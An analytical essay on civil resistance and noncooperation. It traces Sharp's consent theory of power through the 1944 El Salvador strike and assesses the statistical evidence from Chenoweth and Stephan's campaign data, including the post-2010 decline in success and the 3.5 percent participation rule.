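# Mass noncooperation against regimes with modern repression tools, and against rulers who may not need people

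## What civil resistance is and why rulers are said to depend on obedience

Civil resistance is organised struggle by unarmed people who use protest, strikes, boycotts and disobedience against an opponent, usually a government. Many writers call it nonviolent resistance or nonviolent action. One large example is the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79, in which a movement that organised through the country's bazaars brought down the Shah mostly by unarmed means.

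Noncooperation is the part of civil resistance that means withholding work, money, obedience or service. A march shows a government how many people oppose it, while a tax strike deprives it of revenue. In the campaign Mohandas Gandhi launched against British rule in 1920, Indians gave up British titles and boycotted British courts and schools.

A maximalist campaign seeks to remove a national government, expel an occupier or secede. The general strike in El Salvador in May 1944 was maximalist because its organisers demanded that the president step down. American activists who took direct action against nuclear weapons facilities also practised civil resistance, but they wanted to change policy rather than replace the government. Researchers who compare success rates over the past century mostly count maximalist campaigns.

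### The consent theory of power

Around 1552 Étienne de la Boétie, a student at the University of Orléans, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* how one man could hold a million others in subjection when he had no strength beyond what they gave him. The essay, also known in English as *Anti-Dictator*, circulated in manuscript and was not printed in his lifetime. Scholars still dispute how far his friend Montaigne shaped it. La Boétie reasoned that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so the eyes that spy on a people and the arms that beat them must be the people's own. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote, and the tyrant would fall like a colossus without its pedestal. His conclusion depends on the factual claim that a ruler can get those eyes and arms only from the people he rules, which was true in the sixteenth century.

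Later in the essay, La Boétie argued that five or six intimates, rather than guards, keep a tyrant in power. More Roman emperors, he said, were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. Six hundred people profit under the intimates, and six thousand more profit under the six hundred by governing provinces and handling money. Below them, hundreds of thousands or even millions are tied to the tyrant through the same chain. He thought almost as many people see an advantage in tyranny as would want liberty. If so, refusal cannot be a single act of will by a whole people, because those whose service matters most may also have the most to lose.

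Gandhi applied the idea to foreign rule. He wrote *Hind Swaraj* (1910) as a dialogue between a reader and an editor, when some young Indians were turning to terrorism. The reader asks how England could take India and keep it. In the chapter *Why was India lost?*, the editor replies, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them," and adds that Indians keep them there. In *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*, the historian Dietmar Rothermund finds the reasons for the later noncooperation campaign already in *Hind Swaraj*.

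Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned these remarks into a general theory. His *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) runs to 902 pages and catalogues 198 methods. An authorised abridgement, Sharp's *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (2013), keeps the argument and drops nearly all the historical cases. It starts from the premise that rulers have no power of their own and must draw it from six sources:

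- authority, meaning people's acceptance that the ruler has a right to command
- human resources, the number of people who obey and assist
- the skills and knowledge of those people
- intangible factors, such as habits of submission or a shared ideology
- material resources, including property, money, transport and communications
- sanctions, the punishments a ruler can impose.

Each of these sources of power depends on cooperation. Somebody has to collect the revenue, run the railway and staff the prison. Punishment also depends on cooperation, because police officers must obey orders to enforce them, and threats work only on people who fear them. In Sharp's example, shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get the ditch dug. People obey from habit, fear, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference or lack of confidence in themselves, and any of these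 motives can weaken. When enough people stop obeying for long enough, the ruler has no power left. He becomes "simply another man", in the words of the Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, even if his army still has all its equipment and his factories still work.

Sharp calls all this obedience consent, even when people obey out of terror, because terror works through their will. He excludes only bodily force, as when police drag to jail a man who refuses to walk. Sharp grants that force alone can achieve some things, such as moving people, holding them or seizing their property, but he treats these as exceptions because most of what rulers want requires somebody to carry out an order.

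Sharp writes that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to the number of people who disobey and the ruler's dependence on them. A small group of technicians or officers whom the ruler needs may therefore have far more leverage than a million people whom the ruler can do without.

Scholars of civil resistance use "pillars of support" to mean the institutions that keep a ruler in power, such as the police, the army, the civil service, business and the media. Each passes orders down through its ranks, and an order stops at the first rank that refuses to carry it out. Members of a pillar defect when they refuse orders or join the opposition. Sharp gives equal weight to bodies outside the state, such as churches, trade unions and neighbourhood associations, because one person's refusal may go unnoticed and people need organisations that help them refuse together. He expects people to have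 less control over their rulers where these bodies are weak.

### From a student walkout to a ruler's fall

Sharp distinguishes four ways a campaign can succeed. In conversion, the least common, the opponent comes to agree with the resisters. In accommodation, the opponent still disagrees and could hold out, but decides that yielding is the better option. In nonviolent coercion, the ruler remains in office and wants to resist, but can no longer repress the defiance or keep the country running. In disintegration, which Sharp added after 1973, the regime falls apart so completely that no governing body is left to surrender.

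The strike in El Salvador shows how the early steps lead to the later ones. General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez had governed since a coup in 1931. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (ICNC) estimates that up to 30,000 workers and peasants were killed when he suppressed an early revolt. He also had a secret police force and hired informants to monitor private conversations, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *El Salvadorans bring down dictator, 1944*. On Palm Sunday 1944, after he had arranged to stay in office for another term, army units and their civilian allies rose against him and took control of the air force. Loyal units crushed the revolt, and the reprisals went on for weeks.

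University students then tried another method, going on strike on 24 April and circulating typed leaflets that called for a general strike. Each recipient was to type ten more and pass them on. The organisers told people to stay indoors and planned no street demonstrations, to give the police no occasion for violence. Doctors joined by 2 May, and lawyers, engineers, shopkeepers, market women and bank staff soon followed.

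The American ambassador, Walter Thurston, described the result in a telegram to Washington on 6 May, *The Ambassador in El Salvador (Thurston) to the Secretary of State*. Every school, shop, pharmacy and bank in the capital had closed, as had the mayor's office and several other public bureaus. The British-owned railway had stopped, though the American-owned one was still running. Thurston had reports of disaffection in the armed forces. Most of the cabinet had already advised Martínez to resign, but the general had made clear on the radio that he would not. Thurston could not tell whether the strikers could bear the cost for long.

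On 7 May a policeman fired on a group of youths and killed one. TIME identified him as Joseph Wright, aged 17, the son of an American father and a Salvadoran mother. Thousands of people gathered opposite the National Palace after the funeral, and ministers resigned. The army did not attack the crowd because, according to ICNC, commanders doubted that their men would shoot unarmed friends and neighbours. On 8 May Martínez negotiated for hours with the strike's committee and agreed to step down. The legislature accepted his resignation the next day, and the strike continued until he left the country on 11 May.

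The case falls somewhere between accommodation and coercion. Martínez could still bargain, and the committee's manifesto had made leaving easier by promising safety for him, his family and their property. But he had little leverage, with the capital shut, his ministers leaving and his troops' loyalty in doubt. Nothing suggests conversion, and the regime did not disintegrate. The presidency passed to another general, the army survived, and a coup in October ended the political opening that the strike had won.

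Sharp's term for what followed the shooting is "political jiu-jitsu". Later writers usually call it backfire, meaning repression that reduces the ruler's support more than it reduces the opposition. Sharp expects it to work on three groups: outsiders who have not taken sides, the ruler's usual supporters, and the aggrieved population. Wright's death plausibly moved all three. Thurston made a cold, formal visit to Martínez, which Salvadorans took as a sign of American backing, officials quit, and people who had stayed indoors came out. TIME called the death the final push, which seems fair if the stress is on "final", because most of the cabinet had turned against Martínez at least a day earlier over the strike alone. Sharp warns that backfire does not occur in every struggle, and that rulers can ignore hostile opinion until somebody acts on it.

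The case appeals to Sharp's followers because the same ruler, with much the same army, beat the armed Palm Sunday revolt in April and lost to a strike in May. Soldiers under fire from rebels have a reason to fight that soldiers facing closed shops lack. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2008) argues more generally that unarmed campaigns are likelier than armed ones to win over people serving the other side. One country cannot establish this, and the two events were hardly independent. The April revolt had already exposed a split in the army, and the executions after it supplied much of the anger behind the strike. Nor did soldiers refuse an order to fire in May, since their commanders chose not to test whether they would obey one.

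### Three kinds of dependence

The strikers withheld several things from Martínez. Sharp's six sources of power fall into three kinds of dependence, which are worth separating because a ruler may have one without the others.

| What the ruler needs | Sharp's sources | How people withhold it | San Salvador, May 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and taxes | Human resources, skills, material resources | Strikes, boycotts, refusal to pay | Shops, banks and a railway closed |
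| Armed service | Sanctions | Laxity, desertion, mutiny | Commanders doubted that troops would fire |
| Acceptance as legitimate | Authority, intangible factors | Open defiance, resignations, support for a rival authority | Ministers resigned; crowds defied martial law |

The three affect one another. A long strike can leave a government unable to pay its soldiers, and soldiers are less reliable when they no longer think a ruler has the right to command them. But losing one does not always mean losing the others. A government with money from abroad might survive a strike that would have brought down Martínez, provided its troops stayed loyal. An occupying army can do without the affection of the people it occupies. The philosopher Hannah Arendt singled out robot soldiers as what might free a ruler from depending on other people. She was thinking of armed service, and machines that replace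 factory workers raise a separate question.

### The objection that obedience is not a choice

Brian Martin, a sympathiser, gives the best-known criticism of Sharp's theory in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989). Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects, then asks why subjects obey, as if each were deciding alone. Martin points to structures, which are settled patterns of social interaction that no individual can simply leave. Factory workers could in principle walk out and start production elsewhere, but the new site would belong to someone, the police would evict them, and the old firm would hire replacements. Workforces are also divided by pay, skill, sex and ethnicity, and many people gain something from the system that exploits them. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. Even trade unions, which seem ideal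 for organising refusal, have often helped to contain wildcat strikes.

Kate McGuinness (1993) takes the point further in *Gene Sharp's theory of power* by applying the theory to relations between men and women. She draws on the political theorist Carole Pateman, who argued that the social contract tradition never counted women as full individuals. People whom a society does not treat as parties to an agreement have no consent to withdraw. McGuinness also argues that sexual violence, and the threat of it, controls women whether or not they agree to anything. She concludes that something other than withdrawn consent must explain women's successful resistance.

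Sharp already answers part of this criticism. His "consent" includes people who obey only because the consequences of refusing are too severe, and he never claimed that they choose freely. Martin defends the theory on practical grounds, arguing that organisers usually know the local structures well, including who depends on whom and which workers the authorities have bought off, so a simple theory that points to action is more useful to them than a richer one that does not. He also rejects the argument that modern states have become so powerful that popular refusal hardly affects them. Rulers need the consent of police officers and soldiers too, so their refusal also matters.

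These replies work, but they make the theory harder to test. If consent includes compliance at gunpoint, then "all government is based upon consent" is nearly true by definition, and no failed campaign could count against it. The theory's present defenders risk the same problem. *Does nonviolent action still work?* (2026), by Race Maksimovic with Jamila Raqib for the institution that Sharp founded, attributes recent defeats to an "innovation gap", meaning that governments have adapted faster than movements have. That may well be right, but if every defeat can be blamed on poor practice, no number of defeats would count against the theory.

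The claim about dependence is the one that evidence can test, and an older criticism, which McGuinness recounts, weakens it more than the structural criticism does. Lewis Lipsitz and Herbert Kritzer asked in 1975 what happens when a ruler does not want people's obedience. An invader may want only land or minerals and be willing to kill or drive out the few who live there. An occupier with enough personnel of its own can hold even a crowded country without local help. Sharp's defenders can answer that such a ruler still relies on its own soldiers and settlers, and McGuinness accepts this. But then the consent that matters is that of the invader's people, which the inhabitants can only hope to influence from outside.

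## The record of campaigns since 1900 and the fall in success after 2010

To learn how often unarmed campaigns win, researchers need a list of them that includes the failures, not just one case such as the strike in El Salvador. They also need a similar list of armed campaigns for comparison. In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, attended an ICNC workshop where the readings argued, mostly from case studies, that civil resistance could be more effective than armed revolt. Chenoweth thought of Tiananmen Square and Hungary in 1956, and suspected the successes were outliers. Another participant, the political scientist Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study to test the argument, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*.

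### How Chenoweth and Stephan counted

Chenoweth and Stephan's dataset is called NAVCO, now short for Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes. Its first version lists 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They define a campaign as a continuous series of observable actions towards a political goal. It can last days or years, but it must have recognisable leadership, which excludes spontaneous riots. According to Harvard Magazine, it must also have at least 1,000 participants. Nearly all the campaigns are maximalist, and the American civil rights movement is absent because it sought reform.

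Chenoweth and Stephan used different kinds of sources to identify unarmed and armed campaigns. For unarmed campaigns, they searched the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements, checked the cases against encyclopedias, case studies and a bibliography, and then asked specialists which cases were missing. For armed campaigns, they relied mainly on an updated version of the Correlates of War, an academic catalogue that includes only conflicts that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. Some movements used both methods, as the African National Congress did in South Africa. Chenoweth and Stephan classed a campaign as nonviolent if its methods were primarily nonviolent, and as violent if it used a significant amount of violence.

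They sorted outcomes into success, limited success and failure. In 2008 they counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Chenoweth's later work allows one year from the campaign's peak. However, *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) explains that the coders of one later version of the data could credit a victory that came years after the peak if they could show that the campaign had caused it. Limited success means a major concession short of the goal, such as some autonomy for a movement that wanted independence.

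These rules produce some odd results. India's independence movement counts as a partial success, according to Harvard Magazine, because the British left after the one-year deadline. The Salvadoran strike of 1944 would count as a full success, even though a coup ended the political opening five months later. In the 2008 data, ongoing campaigns counted as failures, including West Papua's resistance to Indonesian rule, which began in 1964.

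By Chenoweth and Stephan's count, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of violent ones. Among campaigns that governments had met with force, they estimated that nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully.

### A peak in the 1990s, then a fall

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 by combining a newer version of NAVCO with a second dataset, Major Episodes of Contention. The combined data covered 628 maximalist campaigns, of which 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods and 303 involved organised armed resistance. Among the 565 that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones had succeeded. Another 16 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 12 percent of violent ones had limited success, while 33 percent of nonviolent campaigns and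 61 percent of violent ones failed outright. The overall rates had barely changed from the earlier count, which covered thirteen fewer years and some 240 fewer cases.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns was 21 percent in the mid-1940s, by Holmberg's reading of Chenoweth's figures. It stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010, and reached 65 percent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been under 34 percent. Violent campaigns had been losing effectiveness since the 1970s, and after 2010 only 8 percent succeeded.

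| Campaigns counted | Nonviolent: full success | Violent: full success |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006, all 323 campaigns | 53% | 26% |
| 1900–2019, the 565 that had ended | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2017, preliminary data | 33% | 10% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often in the 2010s than before, but their lead over violent ones widened to about four to one, compared with about two to one over the whole period. People who cite the research often mention only one of these facts.

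The decline may have started before 2010. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) introduced another version of NAVCO, which covers 389 campaigns between 1945 and 2013 and has a separate entry for each year of each campaign. In those data, the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001. Yet in an interview for Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth described the 2000s as an impressively effective decade and credited the "colour revolutions" that removed governments in countries such as Serbia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan. Both can be true if the rate fell from its 1990s peak but stayed above 40 percent in the 2000s, and then fell further. If the decline did start early, anything that spread only in the 2010s could explain only the later part of it.

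Newer figures are scarce. The preliminary rates in the table come from the same interview. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a version of NAVCO that runs to 2021 but gives no release date. The Ash Center, the Harvard institute that hosts the project, counts 627 mass mobilisations in that version but gives no success rates. A 2025 Harvard Magazine profile of Chenoweth repeated the 65 and 34 percent from the 2020 essay and reported that Chenoweth was writing a book tentatively titled "The End of People Power". The rates therefore run only to the end of 2019, before the pandemic.

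According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This is not an update of the 34 percent figure, because it covers movements for democracy rather than all maximalist campaigns. Under NAVCO's rule, a campaign can succeed by removing a president even if it does not bring democracy.

### How much of the fall could be chance

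Chenoweth counted 96 nonviolent campaigns that began between 2010 and 2019. That was far more than the 60 of the previous decade, which had itself been a record, but it is still a small number from which to estimate a rate. Suppose that every campaign in the decade had the same underlying chance of success, and that each outcome was independent of the others. The usual 95 percent margin of error is then

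1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the observed rate and n the number of campaigns. With p at 0.34 and n at 96, the margin is about 9.5 percentage points. The underlying chance could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25 to 43 percent.

The margin of error grows if only finished campaigns are counted. Fifteen of the nonviolent campaigns began in 2019, and 24 others were still running at the end of that year. If all 39 belonged to the 2010s and none had finished, 57 campaigns remain. The margin of error is then about 12 points, giving a range of 22 to 46 percent for the success rate.

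There is good evidence that unarmed campaigns did worse in the 2010s than in the 1990s, because a fall from 65 percent is too large for this kind of chance to explain. Even if the 1990s had seen only 40 nonviolent campaigns, and the 2010s only 57 finished ones, the margin of error on the 31-point fall would be about 19 points. It is much less clear that campaigns did worse in the 2010s than in the least successful earlier decades, and the 1990s may have been the exception. Every decade from the 1960s to the 2000s had a success rate above 40 percent, but a rate just above 40 percent lies inside both ranges for the 2010s.

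The uncertainty is probably larger than the formula implies, because uprisings come in waves. Chenoweth told Nicholasen that activists in the colour revolutions met and learned from one another, and that the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt then set off a wave nobody had expected. When many campaigns use similar methods around the same time, their outcomes are not independent, so 96 campaigns provide less information than 96 independent trials would.

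The treatment of unfinished campaigns could matter more than the margin of error. The overall rates in the 2020 essay exclude them, and presumably the rates by decade do too. Under the rule used in 2008, which counted continuing campaigns as failures, a 34 percent success rate would mean about 33 successes among 96 campaigns. If only 57 of the 96 had finished, more than 57 percent of those would have succeeded, and most of the decline would disappear. The choice of rule affects comparisons between recent and older decades because nearly all the campaigns of the 1990s have had time to finish.

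### Missing failures and the comparison with violence

A protest movement that collapses in its first weeks leaves fewer traces than a war. Chenoweth and Stephan wrote in 2008 that their data might lean towards success because sources mostly report large, mature campaigns, and they called this the study's major limitation. They mainly tried to correct for it by asking specialists to name overlooked failures, but this could not recover failures the specialists had never heard of.

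Fabrice Lehoucq checked the list against South American history in 2015 and found 13 missing campaigns that he thought belonged on it. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those (27 percent) had succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the first version had missed some cases, but that Lehoucq might have applied different criteria for inclusion. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) recounts the exchange.

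The raw gap holds up fairly well against the objection that failed nonviolent campaigns are missing from the data. To bring the nonviolent success rate down from 53 percent to the violent rate of 26 percent, Chenoweth and Stephan would have to have overlooked slightly more failed nonviolent campaigns than all the nonviolent campaigns they found. In the 2011 book that followed their article, they treated half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not come out ahead. Early failures must also be missing on the armed side, because a guerrilla band that the army wiped out in a month would hardly have reached the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

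But a raw gap does not show that choosing nonviolence causes success, because unarmed movements might tend to appear in countries where any opposition would do well. The 2011 book therefore used statistical models that held constant factors such as the country's population, how democratic its government was and whether the government used violence against the campaign. Dworschak reran the eight main models and reproduced the estimates. In three of them, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant, though the book had reported it as highly significant, with a footnote explaining that nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when taken together.

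Dworschak then took the most comprehensive model in which nonviolence still had a significant effect. It used only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because the others lacked data on at least one variable, and the effect was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Dworschak added hypothetical failures, modelled on real failed campaigns that had been excluded for missing data, and repeated this 10,000 times with different draws. In most runs, adding one failure was enough to make the effect statistically insignificant even at the 10 percent level.

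Much of this result depends on the model's choice to hold the number of participants constant. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns win largely because they attract more people, so comparing only campaigns of equal size removes much of the advantage the model is meant to measure. When Dworschak removed participation from the model, the effect of nonviolence grew and withstood the addition of more failed campaigns. Some unmeasured difference between violent and nonviolent movements could still explain that effect. Dworschak concludes that the book's statistics do not robustly show nonviolence to be more effective, and that at most they suggest no difference between the methods, rather than an advantage for violence.

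Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, similarly find that the data do not support the strong, unconditional advantage that the book reported. They too deny that this shows nonviolence backfires. Four months later, in August 2026, Chenoweth and Stephan issued a working paper titled "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The dispute continues, and it concerns the causal claim rather than the success rates of 53 and 26 percent.

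Popularity may be one unmeasured difference between nonviolent and armed campaigns. Movements choose their methods partly by what they expect to work. One that can bring out a cross-section of the country has good reason to strike and march, while one with a narrow following may see arms as its only chance. Popularity would then explain both the choice of nonviolence and the victory. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), who defend civil resistance, raise this point in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, drawing on research by Marianne Dahl and colleagues. If they are right, an unpopular armed group could not double its chances of success by putting down its weapons.

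### Riots inside nonviolent campaigns

Critics also question the label "nonviolent". By Chenoweth's own count, about 40 percent of the nonviolent campaigns since 1900 had a violent flank, meaning a violent group or fringe alongside the main movement. If stone-throwing or arson helped some of these campaigns win, then some of the nonviolent victories in NAVCO were not achieved by nonviolence alone.

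Alexei Anisin pressed this objection in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020). He replaced the two categories with four: nonviolent campaigns, campaigns with unarmed violence such as rioting, campaigns with reactive violence in defence against the state, and fully violent campaigns. He also added cases that NAVCO had missed and extended the list back to 1800. On this count, 48 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, not far below the original 53 percent. More damagingly, campaigns with unarmed or reactive violence succeeded more often than strictly nonviolent ones.

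Onken and colleagues object that the new categories are harder to apply than the old. Anisin classified Madagascar's 1991–93 campaign as unarmed violence, but news reports recorded rock-throwing in only about three of its 147 events (2 percent). If three events are enough to reclassify a campaign, the category will include movements that almost anyone would call peaceful. It also stretches the word "unarmed" by covering Molotov cocktails and home-made grenades.

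They also reply that a very large movement is more likely to win, and more likely to include some people who throw stones and to attract reporters who write about it. Violence and victory could therefore occur together without one causing the other. The sociologist William Gamson reached the same view of his own data on American protest groups, calling violence "more a symptom of success than a cause". The argument is sound, but it applies equally to the claim that nonviolence causes success, since size could also explain that link.

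Anisin found no nonviolent campaigns in the nineteenth century and many violent ones, most of which succeeded. Onken and colleagues point out that the list omits Hungary's struggle for autonomy within the Austrian empire, a largely unarmed campaign that inspired Gandhi. They also doubt that the century is a fair guide to the present, because rebels could then obtain rifles much like those of the soldiers they faced. Machine guns, tanks and aircraft later gave governments a large advantage. Including victories from before that change raises the average success rate for armed struggle but is weak evidence of its prospects now.

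### Which of these problems could create a false decline

A flaw that affects every decade equally can make the success rate too high or too low, but it cannot make the rate fall. For example, the argument that popular movements choose nonviolence affects the comparison with armed struggle but not the trend, unless the kind of movement that chooses nonviolence has changed.

Failures missing from the earlier record could plausibly explain part of the fall. In explaining why the number of campaigns had grown, Chenoweth suggested that new information technology makes it easier to learn of events that would once have gone unreported. If so, researchers are more likely to record a failed campaign from 2015 than a similar one from 1992, and the recorded success rate would fall even if movements were doing as well as before. Better reporting is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since lowering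 the 1990s success rate from 65 to 34 percent would take about nine unrecorded failures for every ten nonviolent campaigns on the list. Lowering it to 50 percent would take only three for every ten, which is more plausible.

A broader dataset may help settle this. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) describes 2,734 episodes between 1955 and 2018, including campaigns for reform as well as maximalist ones. An episode need only have lasted more than a week and involved at least 1,000 people, so the dataset is more likely to include movements that never grew into well-known campaigns. It still excludes movements that the police broke up within days, and its English-language sources probably covered small protests in distant countries less well in 1960 than in 2018.

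Changing the labels that Anisin objects to could make the fall in success look steeper or gentler. Violent fringes became more common after 2010, which some see as a cause of the decline. A stricter definition of nonviolence would therefore remove more campaigns from the 2010s than from earlier decades. The effect on the trend depends on how often the excluded campaigns succeeded.

The one-year rule could in principle distort both comparisons, because it doesn't count late victories as successes, whether the movement is armed or unarmed. It could create a decline in nonviolent success only if nonviolent campaigns were taking longer to win than they used to, so that more of their victories came after the deadline. Holmberg finds that recent campaigns tend to be shorter than older ones, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

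Holmberg's figures also show that the decline disappears when each year of a nonviolent campaign counts as a separate case. By that count, 19.5 percent of cases between 1945 and 1999 were successes, against 21.6 percent between 2000 and 2013. The rate rose slightly because shorter campaigns push the yearly figure up even when fewer of them win. A campaign that wins in its fifth year adds one success and four years without success, while one that wins in its first year adds only a success. Holmberg accepts that the decline is real, and the rate per campaign is the better measure of a movement's prospects.

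The hardest explanation to rule out is that more movements are trying nonviolent resistance. Once it became the standard method of revolt, movements with poorer prospects may have taken it up too, and the average success rate would fall even if the strongest movements did as well as ever. The number of victories may not have fallen much. A success rate above 40 percent for the 60 campaigns that began in the 2000s would mean at least 24 successes, and a rate of 34 percent in the 2010s would mean between 19 and 33, depending on how many campaigns had finished. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth at first wondered whether the decline was a statistical effect of this growth in campaigns, but rejected the idea because armed campaigns had become both rarer and less successful. That reasoning is suggestive but not decisive, because armed groups lost much of their foreign backing when the Cold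 War ended, as Chenoweth notes elsewhere, and this could have lowered their success rate for reasons unrelated to unarmed movements.

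## The 3.5 percent participation threshold

The most widely quoted number from NAVCO is 3.5 percent, the share of a population that supposedly no government can withstand. It descends from a higher figure in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), where the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5 percent of a population could bring down a government, and that no opposition could hope to mobilise more. He based the second claim on the free-rider problem. Everyone who dislikes a ruler gains from his fall, whether or not they take part, so most people leave the danger to others. Lichbach also set out the idea in a three-page article, *The 5% Rule* (1995).

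According to Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Chenoweth checked the conjecture against NAVCO while preparing a workshop for activists, after the 2011 book had come out. Chenoweth made the result public in a 2013 talk in Boulder, Colorado, *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*, saying that no campaign between 1900 and 2006 had failed after achieving the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent of the population. Chenoweth added that every campaign above that level had been nonviolent, and that many campaigns had won with far fewer people. In a BBC article, *The '3.5% rule'* (2019), David Robson wrote that protests past the threshold had never failed to bring about change.

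Chenoweth was more careful in a short paper first issued in 2020, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*. It presents the figure as a description of past movements and "a tendency, rather than a law", and reports a nonviolent movement that failed despite exceeding the threshold.

### What the number measures

The rule concerns peak participation, which is the number of people observers counted at a campaign's largest single event, divided by the national population. For armed campaigns, the coders usually used the largest number of fighters instead. Commons Library, an online collection for activists, stresses that the figure is not a running total. Ten marches of 100,000 people count as 100,000, even if different people came each time. The figure also leaves out sympathisers who stayed at home, a group Chenoweth thinks is usually much larger. Like the rest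 of NAVCO, the figure covers maximalist campaigns.

The word "sustained" in the 2013 talk therefore doesn't match the measurement. A campaign can pass the threshold with one enormous day of protest, but may stay far below it through a year of steady strikes. The largest visible gathering of the Salvadoran strike of 1944 numbered in the thousands, while 3.5 percent of El Salvador's population, then somewhat under two million, would have been around 60,000. Since people took part in the strike mainly by staying away, a count of those in the street is a poor measure of its size.

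The number of people needed to reach the threshold varies widely with a country's population. Chenoweth put it at 11 million for the United States in 2013, and population growth has since raised it to nearly 12 million. The Philippines had about 55 million people when Ferdinand Marcos fell in 1986, so its threshold was about 1.9 million. Bahrain had about 1.2 million residents in 2011, so its threshold was about 42,000.

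It is less clear which population to divide by when a campaign is fighting an occupier. *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, an essay in Convergence, a magazine for left-wing organisers, discusses NAVCO's figures for the First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation that began in 1987. NAVCO records 150,000 participants in the peak year, 1990, or 3.45 percent of the population, which implies a population of about 4.35 million. About two million people lived in the West Bank and Gaza at the time, and over four and a half million in Israel. The coders may have used a figure close to Israel's population. The share of Palestinians under occupation who took part would then be nearer 7.5 percent.

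### Ten campaigns without a failure

Convergence reports that the intifada was the eleventh-largest campaign in the data by share of population, and that it did not achieve its objective. The rule is based on the success of every campaign above 3.5 percent, so there were at most ten such campaigns.

A short run of successes can establish only so much. Suppose that every campaign above the line has the same underlying chance *f* of failing, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that *k* campaigns in a row all succeed is then (1 − *f*)^*k*. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a run, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

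*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*.

With ten campaigns, the shortcut puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 30 percent, and the exact formula puts it at 26 percent. Even if governments survived a quarter of such challenges on average, ten government defeats in a row would not be remarkably unlikely. Chenoweth would have needed 59 successes without a failure to bring the upper limit below 5 percent.

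The run shows that very large campaigns won more often than others. If size made no difference, each of the ten would have had the average nonviolent campaign's 53 percent chance of success, and all ten would succeed about once in 570 tries. But counting them as ten separate successes overstates the evidence, because several were part of the same wave. Chenoweth's examples of successes above the threshold include Czechoslovakia's Velvet Revolution, the Singing Revolution in the Baltic states and the fall of communism in Albania, which all happened in the few years around 1989 when communist rule was collapsing across eastern Europe.

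The evidence for the exact threshold is even weaker. Any list of campaigns has some size above which none failed, and in this one the largest failure happened to involve 3.45 percent of the population. Convergence points out that, taken literally, the rule implies that the Palestinians would have ended the occupation if 152,000 of them had taken part rather than 150,000. Estimates of historical crowds are nowhere near that precise. Robson writes that millions of Filipinos took to the streets of Manila in 1986, which would put the campaign above the threshold if "millions" means two million at once. But the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, lists the same campaign among those that won with 3.5 percent or less.

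The coding of the intifada's outcome is also debatable. Matthews counts it among the campaigns that at least partly succeeded, while Convergence reports that it failed to reach its goal. Both descriptions fit NAVCO's category of limited success. However, if the coders had divided the number of participants by the population of the occupied territories, anyone defending the rule would have had to explain why an uprising with more than twice the threshold participation did not end the occupation.

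### Bahrain and Brunei

The exception Chenoweth reported in 2020 is Bahrain, where a nonviolent movement between 2011 and 2014 drew over 6 percent of the population at its peak (more than 70,000 of 1.2 million people) but decisively failed. The case contradicts both halves of Lichbach's conjecture, since the opposition passed 5 percent and the government survived.

Historians describe the second exception, Brunei in 1962, as an armed revolt, though Harvard Magazine and the Center for American Progress list it beside Bahrain, and some popular accounts call both peaceful protests. Shaw (2016), in *British Counterinsurgency in Brunei and Sarawak, 1962-63*, studies how Britain suppressed the revolt between December 1962 and May 1963. The rebels were the North Kalimantan National Army, a left-wing militia that wanted to overthrow the Sultan. They began by attacking the police station and the power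 station in Brunei Town. SOFO, a military museum in Oxfordshire, puts the militia's strength at about 4,000.

That number probably explains how Brunei passed the 3.5 percent threshold. The 1960 census counted about 84,000 people in the country, so 4,000 fighters would be nearly 5 percent, although the revolt also reached into neighbouring Sarawak and some of the fighters may have lived there. The coders measured armed campaigns by their number of fighters, so the revolt could pass the threshold without any demonstrations. In the 2020 paper, Chenoweth also mentions one nonviolent movement that failed above the threshold, in Bahrain. Brunei therefore most likely counts as a violent campaign, though the paper's wording would also fit a case that Chenoweth added later.

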